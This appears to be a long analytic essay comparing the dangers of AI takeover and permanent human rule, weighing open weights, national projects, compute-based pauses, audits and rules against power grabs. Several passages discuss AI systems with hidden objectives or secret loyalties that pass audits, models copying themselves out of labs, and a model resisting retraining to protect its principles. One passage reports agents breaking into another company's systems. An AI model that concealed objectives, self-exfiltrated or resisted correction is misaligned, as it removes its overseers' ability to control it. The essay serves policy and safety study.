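(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 95%

If AI rulers average 0.1 when alignment is easy and −2.1 when it is hard, their overall average is about −2. This is because almost all AI takeovers would happen in the hard case, even though it started out no more likely than the easy one. Even someone fairly optimistic about alignment should therefore expect an AI takeover to go badly. Human takeovers would come mostly from the easy case, because a would-be ruler needs an AI that obeys.

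The comparison is slightly different for someone deciding whether to work on alignment, because their work matters only where it turns a narrow failure into a narrow success. An AI that developers almost aligned is more likely to have kept some human values than one they never came close to aligning. In those situations an AI takeover might be much better than −2, and Davidson's worry about what humans would do with aligned AI becomes more important.

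### Earlier discussions

People were discussing the question before 2025. One person who replied to the note recalled that it had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that several people who had considered it thought a human takeover was probably better in expectation, for much the same reasons Davidson discusses. This person thought the note's arguments pointed to that conclusion too, with a lot of uncertainty. That reading is understandable, because Davidson says the selection effect should increase people's worry about AI, and his conclusion depends heavily on arguments about sadism and competence and on the hope that AI values won't be alien.

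Another participant in these debates guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of a future under human control. They were picturing control by something like the existing power structures in Western countries and AI companies, which they trusted more than the likely results of AI training. A usurper's rule would be worse than that, and if it were worth less than 10% of that future, the guess would support Davidson. The participant had spent about a day on the question and estimated that the people they would trust on it had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

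A human takeover could take forms other than rule by one tyrant. A government or the shareholders of an AI company might take control, or one person might build an AI to carry out his values and then lose the ability to redirect it. A group could rule less harshly than its worst member would alone, if the others can restrain him. An AI that nobody can redirect would act on a usurper's values without being able to reconsider them.

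Who gets the chance to seize power depends on circumstances as well as character. If a company secured its most capable models well, the people most likely to seize power would be its executives and the officials who oversee it. Poor security would add anyone ruthless and skilled enough to steal the models from a large company or a government. One reader of the note thought such people would probably be worse than a typical AI that took over. Better security would therefore improve the average human ruler in the comparison and make some takeovers of both kinds less likely.

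## The view that the choice is false, tested on particular policies

Several writers deny, for different reasons, that people have to accept the danger of a human ruler to escape the danger of an AI ruler, or the reverse. Arguing over which ruler would be worse can suggest that this choice is necessary.

### What its supporters claim

Nielsen starts with a doomsday cult member who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. An aligned system might refuse, but armies and people who dislike censorship will want systems that don't, and removing the refusals from a model that anyone can download is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents.

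Nobody in this story has lost control of an AI, and the cultist doesn't want to rule anyone, so Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to treat control as the main issue. He cares about how much destructive power superintelligence makes available, and a person with an obedient system can have as much of it as a rogue system can.

Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence will end up in charge of everything, aligning it is essential. Nielsen didn't deny this, but replied that companies will pay for alignment anyway because it helps them sell their products. He would rather people worked on things the market doesn't supply, such as new institutions, defences against dangerous technologies, and a pause or slowdown. He judges any piece of work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up abilities elsewhere in society.

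Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, rejects rulers of every kind, whether an AI, a government or a safety-conscious company. Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, was responding partly to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tentatively imagined an economy where AI systems decide how to share out resources among people. To Barak this looks like a benevolent dictatorship by AI. Because AI systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, he worries that power will go by default to the few who can afford them, or to the AI itself. But he thinks people can still choose otherwise by building checks and balances into the way they make and use AI.

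Barak also points out that people in power have long used threats, including real ones, to take away freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. He still thinks the loss of liberty wasn't worth it. These examples are good evidence that officials overreach, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because neither threat was likely to end civilisation and Americans could later undo some of the damage.

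Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), are more specific about what to build. They call both fears legitimate and the choice between them a "false dichotomy". They want permanently funded non-profit institutions that would work on the most advanced AI, train researchers, advise governments and share knowledge without always publishing models. They compare this to patents, which give inventors temporary protection in return for explaining their inventions, and to the approval of new medicines, where regulators don't rely only on what the manufacturer tells them. They concede that leading AI companies once set out to do something similar but needed so much money that they brought in profit-making businesses. They think lasting support from governments, industry and philanthropists could prevent this from happening again.

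Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), proposes a "research commons" that would give independent scientists enough computing power and access to advanced models to work at the frontier. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies, but hopes that having less money would lead its scientists to ideas the companies overlook. Asawa and Gonzalez thank him for his help with their essay, so the two proposals aren't independent.

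Hardly anyone disputes that a future without either kind of ruler is possible. It is harder to show that people can get there without raising one risk to lower the other, and whether they can varies from policy to policy.

### Publishing model weights

Bostrom analysed openness in 2017, when the question was mainly whether to publish code and scientific ideas. His reasoning applies even more strongly to open weights, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it.

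He thinks openness makes the control problem harder because it narrows the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer has a working superintelligence but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If rivals are close behind, waiting means giving up the lead to someone less careful. Using a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one would have the same effect. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without the safeguards.

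By 2026 the gap was shorter than the delay in his example. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If the leading company stopped for six months, open models would catch up before the pause ended. But their progress might also slow, to the extent that it depends on distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a better one.

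Openness has a more favourable effect on the political problem. If many developers have similar systems, any one of them is less likely to become strong enough to control everyone else. But Bostrom adds that openness also makes it more likely that a small group of people reaches superintelligence first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. If they all work in secret, each group has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups a disproportionate advantage. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size, the large laboratory has a 10,000 / 11,000 chance, or about 91%. If they all publish everything, and the winner is whoever adds the last idea, a group's chance is proportional to its number of researchers, so the large laboratory's chance falls to 50%.

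Openness spreads influence over AI if ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness shifts influence towards those who already have wealth and data centres, including governments. The situation in 2026 looks closer to the second case, since Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to lead its development.

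Bostrom doubts Altman's 2015 hope that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Open development also makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so all their AIs could have the same flaw. Peaceful competition among AIs for human customers, like that among companies, may require a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law.

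Openness does help safety in some ways. Bostrom notes that developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get less feedback about safety. Outsiders can correct them. Nielsen reluctantly favours open frontier models partly because outside testers of closed models have limited access and want to stay on good terms with the company. In one real case, the AI company Hugging Face used open models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to an executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

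Supporters and critics of open weights both base their case on the fact that nobody can disable the weights once they are released. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a news site's summary of the magazine's reporting, explains that Anthropic can screen requests to its closed models and shut down accounts, but no developer can revoke a downloaded model. In the same summary, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models can protect people's access to information from government interference. Any power that let officials recall a dangerous model from terrorists would also let them take useful models away from their opponents.

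Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which AI companies would get relief from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had judged them safe. It admits that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave power concentrated.

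Another compromise is to publish now and stop before the models become dangerous. Bostrom sees the appeal, because early openness has fewer drawbacks, but says that a developer who can stop publishing hasn't made a credible promise to share advanced AI. Such a developer would withhold the models that would do most to prevent a monopoly.

It helps to ask what developers should publish, as Krakovna did in *Clopen AI* (2016), soon after OpenAI's launch. Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and who governs it. Such openness doesn't give a careless rival a powerful system, and it makes the plans of the people in charge easier to see.

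### One national project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, considers how a single project would change the race to build AI, the security of the models and the distribution of power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though its own teams might still compete. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because governments could also restrain the race by regulating several companies, and competition gives companies reasons to publish safety research and expose one another's faults. A single project could either intensify or ease a race with China.

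The effect on security is unclear too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources to protect them, but it would also be a more tempting target. A reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people could leak secrets or spy.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer people outside it would have the skills and motive to expose wrongdoing. It wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so people outside it would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Its founders could build in checks and balances, or let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But the project could abandon these rules once it had enormous power, and it would have no competitors to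 restrain it against its will.

Forethought calls the overall effect of a single project very unclear, but its best guess is that one would do more harm than good because of the concentration of power. However, it puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought that risk was 50%, and expected a single project to reduce it substantially, could accept much of Forethought's reasoning and still favor a single project.

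Another objection is that every project is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes. The chance that at least one of five independent projects does so is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Treating the projects' risks as independent overstates the problem if they use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail together. The same arithmetic applies to the people in charge. If the leaders of each project have a 5% chance of trying to seize power, five projects carry a 23% chance of at least one attempt. Having several projects does give a better chance of stopping an attempt. But if an attempt by the leaders of a single project always succeeds, five projects are safer than one only if each attempt has at least about an 80% chance of failing.

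The remaining projects might also stop an escaped AI, but probably less reliably than they would stop a human usurper. A rival project's AI would be a serious threat to the usurper, but it might have the same hidden flaw as the escaped AI and be willing to cooperate with it.

Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests, for example, a central project that does only the basic training and safety testing, and must then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores another possibility, a project run by several governments. If none of them could take over the data centres alone, several would have to agree before anyone could misuse it.

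### A pause or licences, enforced by monitoring computing power

Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than code. Bostrom noted in 2017 that governments could control computing power to some extent. A government could count the chips in large data centres, check what companies used them for, and require a licence for any training run above a certain size. Forethought suggests a similar system for keeping several projects safe, in which a central body must approve the training of significantly more capable AI. A pause would work the same way, except that nobody would get approval.

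Either policy would lower the risk of AI takeover by giving developers more time than a close race allows. The effect on concentrated control depends on whether anybody is exempt. If a pause also binds the government and its armed forces, nobody gets the obedient superhuman workforce that a usurper would need. The leading companies would stay ahead, but only with today's systems. If the military can carry on in secret, or if a few licence holders can build systems that are forbidden to everyone else, the policy creates the advantage that critics of licensing warned about in 2023.

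The policy also becomes harder to enforce over time. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train, and better chips and methods halve the cost every year (invented figures again). After ten years it would cost about $1 million. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses instead of a few enormous buildings. To avoid this, governments would have to find a lasting solution before the cost fell too far, or restrict research and chip production too, as Krueger's plan to remove advanced chips would partly do.

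The governments that run such a regime could disable it. One of them could cheat, or they could agree to end the pause when it suited them. Mutual inspection would help against cheating, because each country would have a reason to expose the others. It would do little to stop a government that followed the treaty abroad from using licences to reward its friends at home.

### Audits and security inside laboratories

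An AI with goals of its own and an AI secretly loyal to a company's chief executive could look the same in testing, because both would appear to obey while working towards something else. Auditors who search for hidden objectives could therefore catch either without knowing in advance which they were looking for. 80,000 Hours worries that a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, so auditors would need to start early.

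Audits can't prevent every power grab, because some loyalties aren't secret. 80,000 Hours describes military AI systems whose developers openly train them to obey a head of state rather than the law. Those systems could pass an audit for hidden objectives and still carry out a coup. Auditors may also fail to detect hidden objectives if one company's AI is much more sophisticated than anything they have.

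A company can weaken an audit without forbidding it. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that private laboratories still decide who gets access, when they get it, what they may examine and how much the public learns. A law could take those decisions away from companies, but a government could still classify its own systems to hide them. Auditors from several countries or political parties would be harder to silence.

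Good security also works against both dangers. It makes it harder for outsiders to steal a model, for employees to tamper with its training, and for the model to copy itself to computers elsewhere. But the people in charge of the laboratory are usually in charge of its security too, so they could exempt themselves or use secrecy to hide what they were doing from regulators. In 80,000 Hours' story of Apex AI, the company supplies the security for the council that is supposed to oversee it. 80,000 Hours therefore also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, which would make it riskier for executives to switch off controls quietly.

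### Rules that forbid help with a power grab

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, forbids them to help with illegitimate power grabs. If the training works, AI workers will have something like the conscience that has led soldiers to refuse orders. The rule could also reduce the risk of AI takeover, since a model with a strong aversion to illegitimate power may be less willing to seize power for itself.

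Whoever controls the training can remove the rule. A developer could rewrite the document, or keep the published version and train a separate model without the rule for its own use or for an army. Anyone with the weights can also try to remove the rule. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

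Making the rule harder to remove would create a different problem. A model that resisted retraining to keep its principles would be protecting its objectives from correction, which is one of the main things people fear from a misaligned system. It could also be wrong about what counts as a power grab. A safer model would refuse the order but let its developers retrain it or shut it down, and a determined usurper would then retrain it.

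The rule is still useful, because retraining takes time and expert help, and both give other people a chance to notice. It works best alongside audits of the new model and security that prevents one person from changing the training alone. Barak, who favours training such limits into models, says that a model's good personality "is never a substitute for our democratic process".

### Wider access without open weights

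Forethought goes into more detail than 80,000 Hours about how to share capabilities so that no company gets too far ahead. The leading company could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell rival projects the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. Its competitors would then never be very far behind, but the public wouldn't get the weights.

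Such measures limit a usurper's advantage and let more people use AI for defence. They also narrow the gap between rivals, which could make it harder to pause development, as Bostrom warned about openness. This risk should be smaller if only a few supervised companies get the weights.

Two episodes in 2026 showed that both the US government and Anthropic can restrict people's use of AI models. Asawa and Gonzalez cite a US government directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to impose it.

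These powers matter more when there are few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says that three providers account for roughly 88% of large US organisations' use of AI through paid connections to the providers' models. Its author works for Reflection, a company with an interest in open models, but the point doesn't depend on the exact figure. Revocable access is safer than open weights because the supplier can cut off a terrorist, but it offers less protection against the supplier, which can also cut off a newspaper, a court or a rival.

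The institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez propose would reduce this problem for researchers, because companies would no longer decide alone who could study a model and when the research had to stop. Building data centres in democracies outside the United States, another of 80,000 Hours' suggestions, would reduce it for countries. In both cases, however, a funder with enough influence could still withdraw the money for the computers.

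### Somebody has to enforce the limits

The most serious reply to people who reject the choice is Bostrom's vulnerable world argument, which starts from the same danger that Nielsen emphasises. Bostrom argues that if AI makes it easy to kill millions of people, someone needs enough power to stop everyone who might do it.

The number of people who could do it matters enormously. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes an organism which could devastate the natural environment cheap to create and very expensive to defend against. If ten independent groups each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing it, the combined risk is about 1% a year. With a thousand such groups it is about 63%. (Both figures are invented.)

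A commenter in an online discussion of power concentration thought that defences, deterrence and control of dangerous materials would all fail unless AI was also restricted. Defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could easily design, and they would take time to install. Deterrence has worked with nuclear weapons because few countries have them, and it wouldn't work on people who want destruction. Controlling dangerous materials is feasible for uranium, but if any laboratory could make the weapon, inspectors would have to watch every laboratory in the world. On this view, restricting the most powerful AI would be easier. The enforcers would need better AI than the people they were policing, and their surveillance would have to expand as training became cheaper.

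This argument is strong if cheap, unstoppable weapons exist. Nielsen thinks they probably do, but he calls this an intuition that nobody can yet prove, and says an acquaintance he respects finds it extremely unlikely. He also gives fire as an example of a cheap danger that people have learned to live with. Anybody can start a fire for nothing, and in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, while fires caused about $55 billion in losses. But those defences took thousands of years to develop, and a weapon a few orders of magnitude worse than fire might not leave time to develop new ones.

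Even if enforcement is necessary, one person doesn't have to command it. Nielsen suggests studying why the US Defense Department, despite its power, has never carried out a coup. Courts, elections, Congress and a professional tradition presumably help explain this. But officers planning a coup would also have to persuade thousands of people to follow them, and an enforcement agency that relied on AI wouldn't. The commenter who argued for enforcement suggested putting a small number of AIs under wider political control, for example by having Congress vote on their priorities. That would keep the enforcers' technical advantage but divide the authority to use it. It would also require AIs that obeyed Congress rather than whoever physically controlled the data centre, so it would depend on the same audits and security as before.

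Nielsen thinks that measures such as "provably beneficial surveillance" would have to spread power to work, but says he can't see a complete path to success. Asawa and Gonzalez leave the design of their institutions to the people who would run them. Their proposals would give the public better information about AI and more independent experts, but neither institution could stop a determined government or shut down a dangerous project in another country.

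### Which policies force a choice

Publishing the weights of the most capable models forces a choice between the two risks, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. Licensing also forces a choice if it leaves a few companies or officials with systems nobody else may build. A single national project forces one only if it would substantially reduce the risk of AI takeover. Forethought doubts that it would, and if Forethought is right, there is no trade-off and the project is a bad idea.

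A pause on AI training that binds governments as well as companies can lower both risks while training remains expensive enough for inspectors to find. As training gets cheaper, the pause will need more intrusive enforcement, and policymakers will again have to choose which risk to reduce.

Audits, security inside laboratories, rules against power grabs, and openness about safety and goals now require little choice between preventing unfriendly superintelligence and preventing concentrated control. People who disagree about which outcome is worse can support all of them. The same is true of supervised access, as long as it doesn't bring careless rivals too close to the lead. But executives or officials could end most of these measures, so they will last only if several independent groups can see when that happens and have enough power to object.

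## Whether permanent rule by a few would be as bad as extinction

Some policies reduce one of the two dangers by increasing the other. Anyone evaluating such policies needs to judge roughly how bad permanent rule by a few would be compared with extinction. The answer depends on what makes a future good or bad, and on whether such rule could be permanent.

### Three standards and four cases

We can compare four futures. In the first, everyone dies. In the second, an AI that doesn't care about people takes over but leaves some of them alive. In the third, cruel people rule the world. In the fourth, the rulers let everyone live comfortably but hold all political power. We assume for now that the last three never end.

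People who rank these futures differently often use different standards. One is how well life goes for people alive today. Another is the value of the whole long-term future, including everyone who might live. A third is freedom from domination, which requires that nobody has unchecked power over anybody else.

| | Welfare of people alive now | Value of the whole future | Freedom from domination |
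| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Everyone loses the rest of their life | Almost all lost, unless AI creates something valuable | Nobody left to be free |
| Survival under an indifferent AI | Very uncertain | Almost all lost, with the same exception | Lost |
| Cruel human rule | Worse than death for some | Possibly worse than nothing | Lost |
| Comfortable human rule | Better than today for most | Anything from a tiny share to a large one | Lost |

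By the first standard, comfortable rule would be far less bad than extinction. 80,000 Hours notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and that almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Many of them would become far richer under such rule. They have no meaningful vote now, but they would lose the chance of ever getting one.

By the second standard, permanent rule by a few can look nearly as bad as extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways for humanity to lose its potential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with "little or no value". What counts as little value depends on the moral theory. An EA Forum entry on dystopias points out that for a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering,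 even a world where everyone lived like the most privileged people in today's richest countries might qualify, because a universe designed for happiness could contain enormously more of it.

Suppose such a universe would be worth 1,000,000, the comfortable world 1,000 and extinction 0 (invented figures). Measured by what humanity misses, comfortable rule is 99.9% as bad as extinction. But the remaining 0.1% includes every good life anyone in that world will ever live. I find it hard to believe this difference is minor, which is a reason not to rely on the second standard alone.

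How bad an AI takeover would be also depends on the moral theory. The same entry describes Bostrom's scenario of an advanced civilisation that continues without a single conscious being. This would be a catastrophe under many theories, but someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not see it as one, because nobody there suffers.

### Why a kind ruler is still a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even this outcome would be a disaster. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if that power is never used. A dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only for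 as long as the owner allows it.

According to this account, laws in a working democracy also interfere with people's choices but don't dominate anyone, because citizens can challenge them and ultimately throw out the government. A friendly superintelligence might consult people and carry out their wishes, but they couldn't stop it if it changed its mind. Sparrow argues that people would depend on the will of even an AI that was certain never to want to harm anyone, as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. To avoid this, the AI would have to be incapable of acting against them, and he doubts anybody could build a superintelligence with such limits. Making its motives unchangeable would also make any mistake in them permanent.

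Sparrow adds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so the argument applies directly to human rulers. If anything, it is stronger for them, because nobody can design a person who is incapable of turning cruel. A kind ruler might grow bitter or lose his position to someone worse, and his subjects could only hope that neither happened. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Rich and comfortable subjects would fail it if the ruler could take everything away at any time.

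A human who rules through AI has a weakness that a superintelligence lacks, because his AI systems could also be subject to someone else's authority. If they would refuse his orders when a court or an elected assembly told them to, citizens could contest his decisions, and he would be a powerful official rather than an absolute ruler.

This standard explains what is wrong with comfortable rule, but it doesn't help much in ranking the four futures. A cruel ruler and a kind one have the same power to interfere, so both fail equally, though almost anyone would choose the kind one. If the goal is only to end domination, extinction achieves it, because nobody is left to dominate. It makes more sense to want free people to exist, and extinction and permanent rule both fail that test completely. Sparrow doesn't claim that freedom outweighs everything else. He accepts that people might sometimes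 be right to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat, and staying alive seems to me a good enough reason to do so.

### What could still bring a regime down

Caplan attributed the fall of past totalitarian regimes to military defeat and trouble over succession, and 80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI could remove both causes, along with strikes and revolts. Each of these claims depends on conditions that might not hold.

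Strikes and revolts could threaten a regime until automation was nearly complete. A regime that still needed a few thousand technicians to make chips or repair power stations might depend on them more than any government today depends on so few people. But these technicians would be easier to watch and bribe than a whole working class, so this protection could be weak as well as temporary.

AI systems that kept following a dead ruler's instructions could maintain a regime that nobody alive wants. Ord divides permanent dystopias by whether most, some or none of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum entry illustrates the last kind with an example from Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anybody who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. That society would collapse if enough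 people agreed to stop at once, but their agreement wouldn't be enough if machines did the killing.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, discusses other sources of change, including the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the difficulty of supervising a large society. He imagines a world of "digital people", minds running on computers, who need not age. Whoever controls the computers could monitor everything they do and reset their world if something important changed. With less extreme technology, these sources of change would be weaker than today but wouldn't disappear.

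Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the most likely to last, because better technology helps attackers as well as defenders. It could still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead of several centuries of progress, or if the great powers divided up space and agreed to leave one another alone. It could also end if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. In the last two cases, several tyrannies could each become permanent without any of them ruling the world.

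If competition did last, people still might not be free. Karnofsky suggests that the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings might populate most of the galaxy and do little except struggle for resources. He is "far from confident" about this and calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument about this century.

### Whether the AI would stay loyal

According to *What is lock in*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers values locked in if an AI singleton, a single top decision-maker for the world, holds them and they don't change. For a human regime, the equivalent condition is that its AI keeps obeying the ruler, or his instructions after he dies. Riedel explored the subject further with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022.

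Karnofsky takes one method of preserving values from Riedel's notes. Digital error correction means keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo changes. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its AI's instructions, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Every year it restores all three to the version that at least two of them share. The method fails only if two or more copies go wrong in the same year:

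3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001%, so a digital regime could in principle be much more stable than one that relies on people to pass on its beliefs.

Copying protects against independent accidents, but not against a fault that every copy shares, such as a hidden objective from training. It also doesn't settle what the instructions mean in situations their author never imagined. For example, an order to favour the ruler's family is clear enough for a few generations, but after a thousand years most of the population might be his descendants.

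Upgrading its AI also puts a regime at risk, because each new generation could be secretly disloyal. If the chance were 1% per generation (an invented figure), the chance that 100 generations in a row were loyal would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A regime without rivals could stop upgrading and reset its systems before they learned anything inconvenient, but a regime with rivals would fall behind if it did that. Competition therefore threatens a regime from outside and also makes it harder to keep the AI loyal.

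To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a total annual risk of collapse of about 0.07% or less. To have the same chance of lasting a million years, it needs a risk a thousand times lower. Nobody has run a government of advanced AI systems for even one year, so there is no evidence that these figures are achievable. Nothing rules them out either, and a regime could reach them later if it survived long enough to fix its early weaknesses.

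AI that turned against its human rulers wouldn't necessarily free anyone else. It would already run the army and the economy, so the fall of the human regime could simply be an AI takeover delayed by three centuries.

### How good it could be

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why a future under a few rulers might turn out all right, though it doesn't find them particularly compelling. One is that AI could create so much wealth that rulers could be generous while giving up very little of it. If the world produced a thousand times as much as today and the rulers left everyone else just 1% of it (invented figures again), everyone else would have ten times today's world output. Rulers who could never lose power would also have no practical reason to censor people or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. And some rulers might have taken control reluctantly,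 because they saw no other way to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) mentions several leaders who rose to power within rather autocratic systems and still adopted relatively good policies, including Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev. These examples are somewhat reassuring, but all three men had to worry about rivals or foreign powers. Marcus Aurelius also left the empire to his son Commodus, whom historians judge much more harshly. Life extension or a loyal AI could have preserved Marcus Aurelius's policies, along with his mistakes.

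Rulers who thought hard about right and wrong might correct those mistakes themselves. 80,000 Hours accepts that they could even reflect more than people would in an ordinary future, but they would draw on a narrow range of experience. It asks what would have happened if the Romans' moral blind spots had become permanent policy. A thoughtful Roman emperor might have treated slaves more gently without asking whether slavery should exist. In a society with many centres of power, other people can raise such questions and try living differently.

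The hopeful case is strongest for the material welfare of people alive now. It is weaker for the whole future, which would go well only if the rulers were both kind and open to being wrong, and it doesn't address the problem of domination.

### How bad it could be

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* is about outcomes that could be far worse than extinction. S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AI and the technology to upload minds to computers, which could make them immortal. Such a dictator would end any prospect of a better future, and nobody would be left to restrain his sadism.

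If digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, a cruel ruler could torment them as well as people. He could create as many as his computers could run and prevent them from dying. Deliberate cruelty is especially dangerous because someone who wants suffering will look for efficient ways to cause it.

Vast suffering doesn't require cruelty. DiGiovanni compares s-risks to factory farming, which exists to produce cheap meat. It killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, up from at least 10 billion a year in the 1970s. An indifferent AI could similarly cause suffering, for example by using huge numbers of conscious digital minds as labour or by running detailed simulations of evolution. A comfortable human regime could do the same if its rulers never asked whether those minds could feel. DiGiovanni thinks that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks,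 because an aligned system can serve a sadist and a misaligned one may have no reason to create anything that suffers.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Althaus and Baumann call their specific scenarios speculative and are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen the broader conditions that make such disasters more likely. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

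But even a small chance could change the ranking. Score extinction at 0, comfortable permanent rule at +10 and deliberate suffering on a vast scale at −1,000, and suppose that every permanent human regime ends up as one or the other. If *p* is the chance of the worst case, permanent human rule is better than extinction on average only when:

10 × (1 − *p*) > 1,000 × *p*

This requires *p* to be below about 1%. If the worst case scored only −10, human rule would be better for any *p* below 50%. The result depends mostly on the invented scores, and moral theories disagree about them enormously. Some of the views DiGiovanni describes give absolute priority to preventing intense suffering, so no amount of comfort could make up for it. Others, including classical utilitarianism, allow enough happiness to outweigh it.

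The same test applies to an AI that leaves people or other conscious beings alive. An AI takeover might not be quick and painless, so someone who fears vast suffering more than extinction should ask which kind of ruler is more likely to cause it.

### Tyranny that ends and tyranny that doesn't

For people alive when a tyranny begins, it may hardly matter whether it lasts one century or a million, because they'll be dead before either ends. By the standard of the whole future, the difference is enormous. Suppose nine out of ten world tyrannies fall after a thousand years, while the tenth lasts for the billion years that Bostrom thinks civilisation might have. The expected time under tyranny is:

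0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000,900 years

The temporary tyrannies contribute only 900 of those years. By this standard, the chance that a tyranny never ends therefore matters most, and a single estimate of "the risk of tyranny" doesn't show it. History has many examples of tyrannies that fell and none of a permanent one, so it can help to estimate how often people seize power, but not how often they would keep it forever.

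The expected loss from human rule needs two terms:

chance of temporary tyranny × its badness + chance of permanent tyranny × its badness

A temporary tyranny can also become permanent, even if it looks fragile, by fixing its weaknesses before it falls. Karnofsky points out that a society that isn't locked in keeps getting new chances to become so, and may never get a chance to change back once it is. If a tyranny has a 20% chance of falling and a 5% chance of making itself permanent in each decade, the probability that it eventually becomes permanent is 0.05 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 20%.

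*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to get it back. The definition includes cases where people survive and prosper, so a regime can qualify even if people live comfortably under it. Handing many decisions to AI doesn't qualify as long as people can still replace the systems or reverse the arrangement.

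If a ruler might one day give power back, the best future is still possible, which is the problem Carlsmith noticed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses lost expected value as an alternative to lost potential. If there is a 10% chance that the ruler will restore freedom, 90% of the expected value of a free future is lost. His subjects can do nothing to raise that chance, so for them the loss is already close to permanent.

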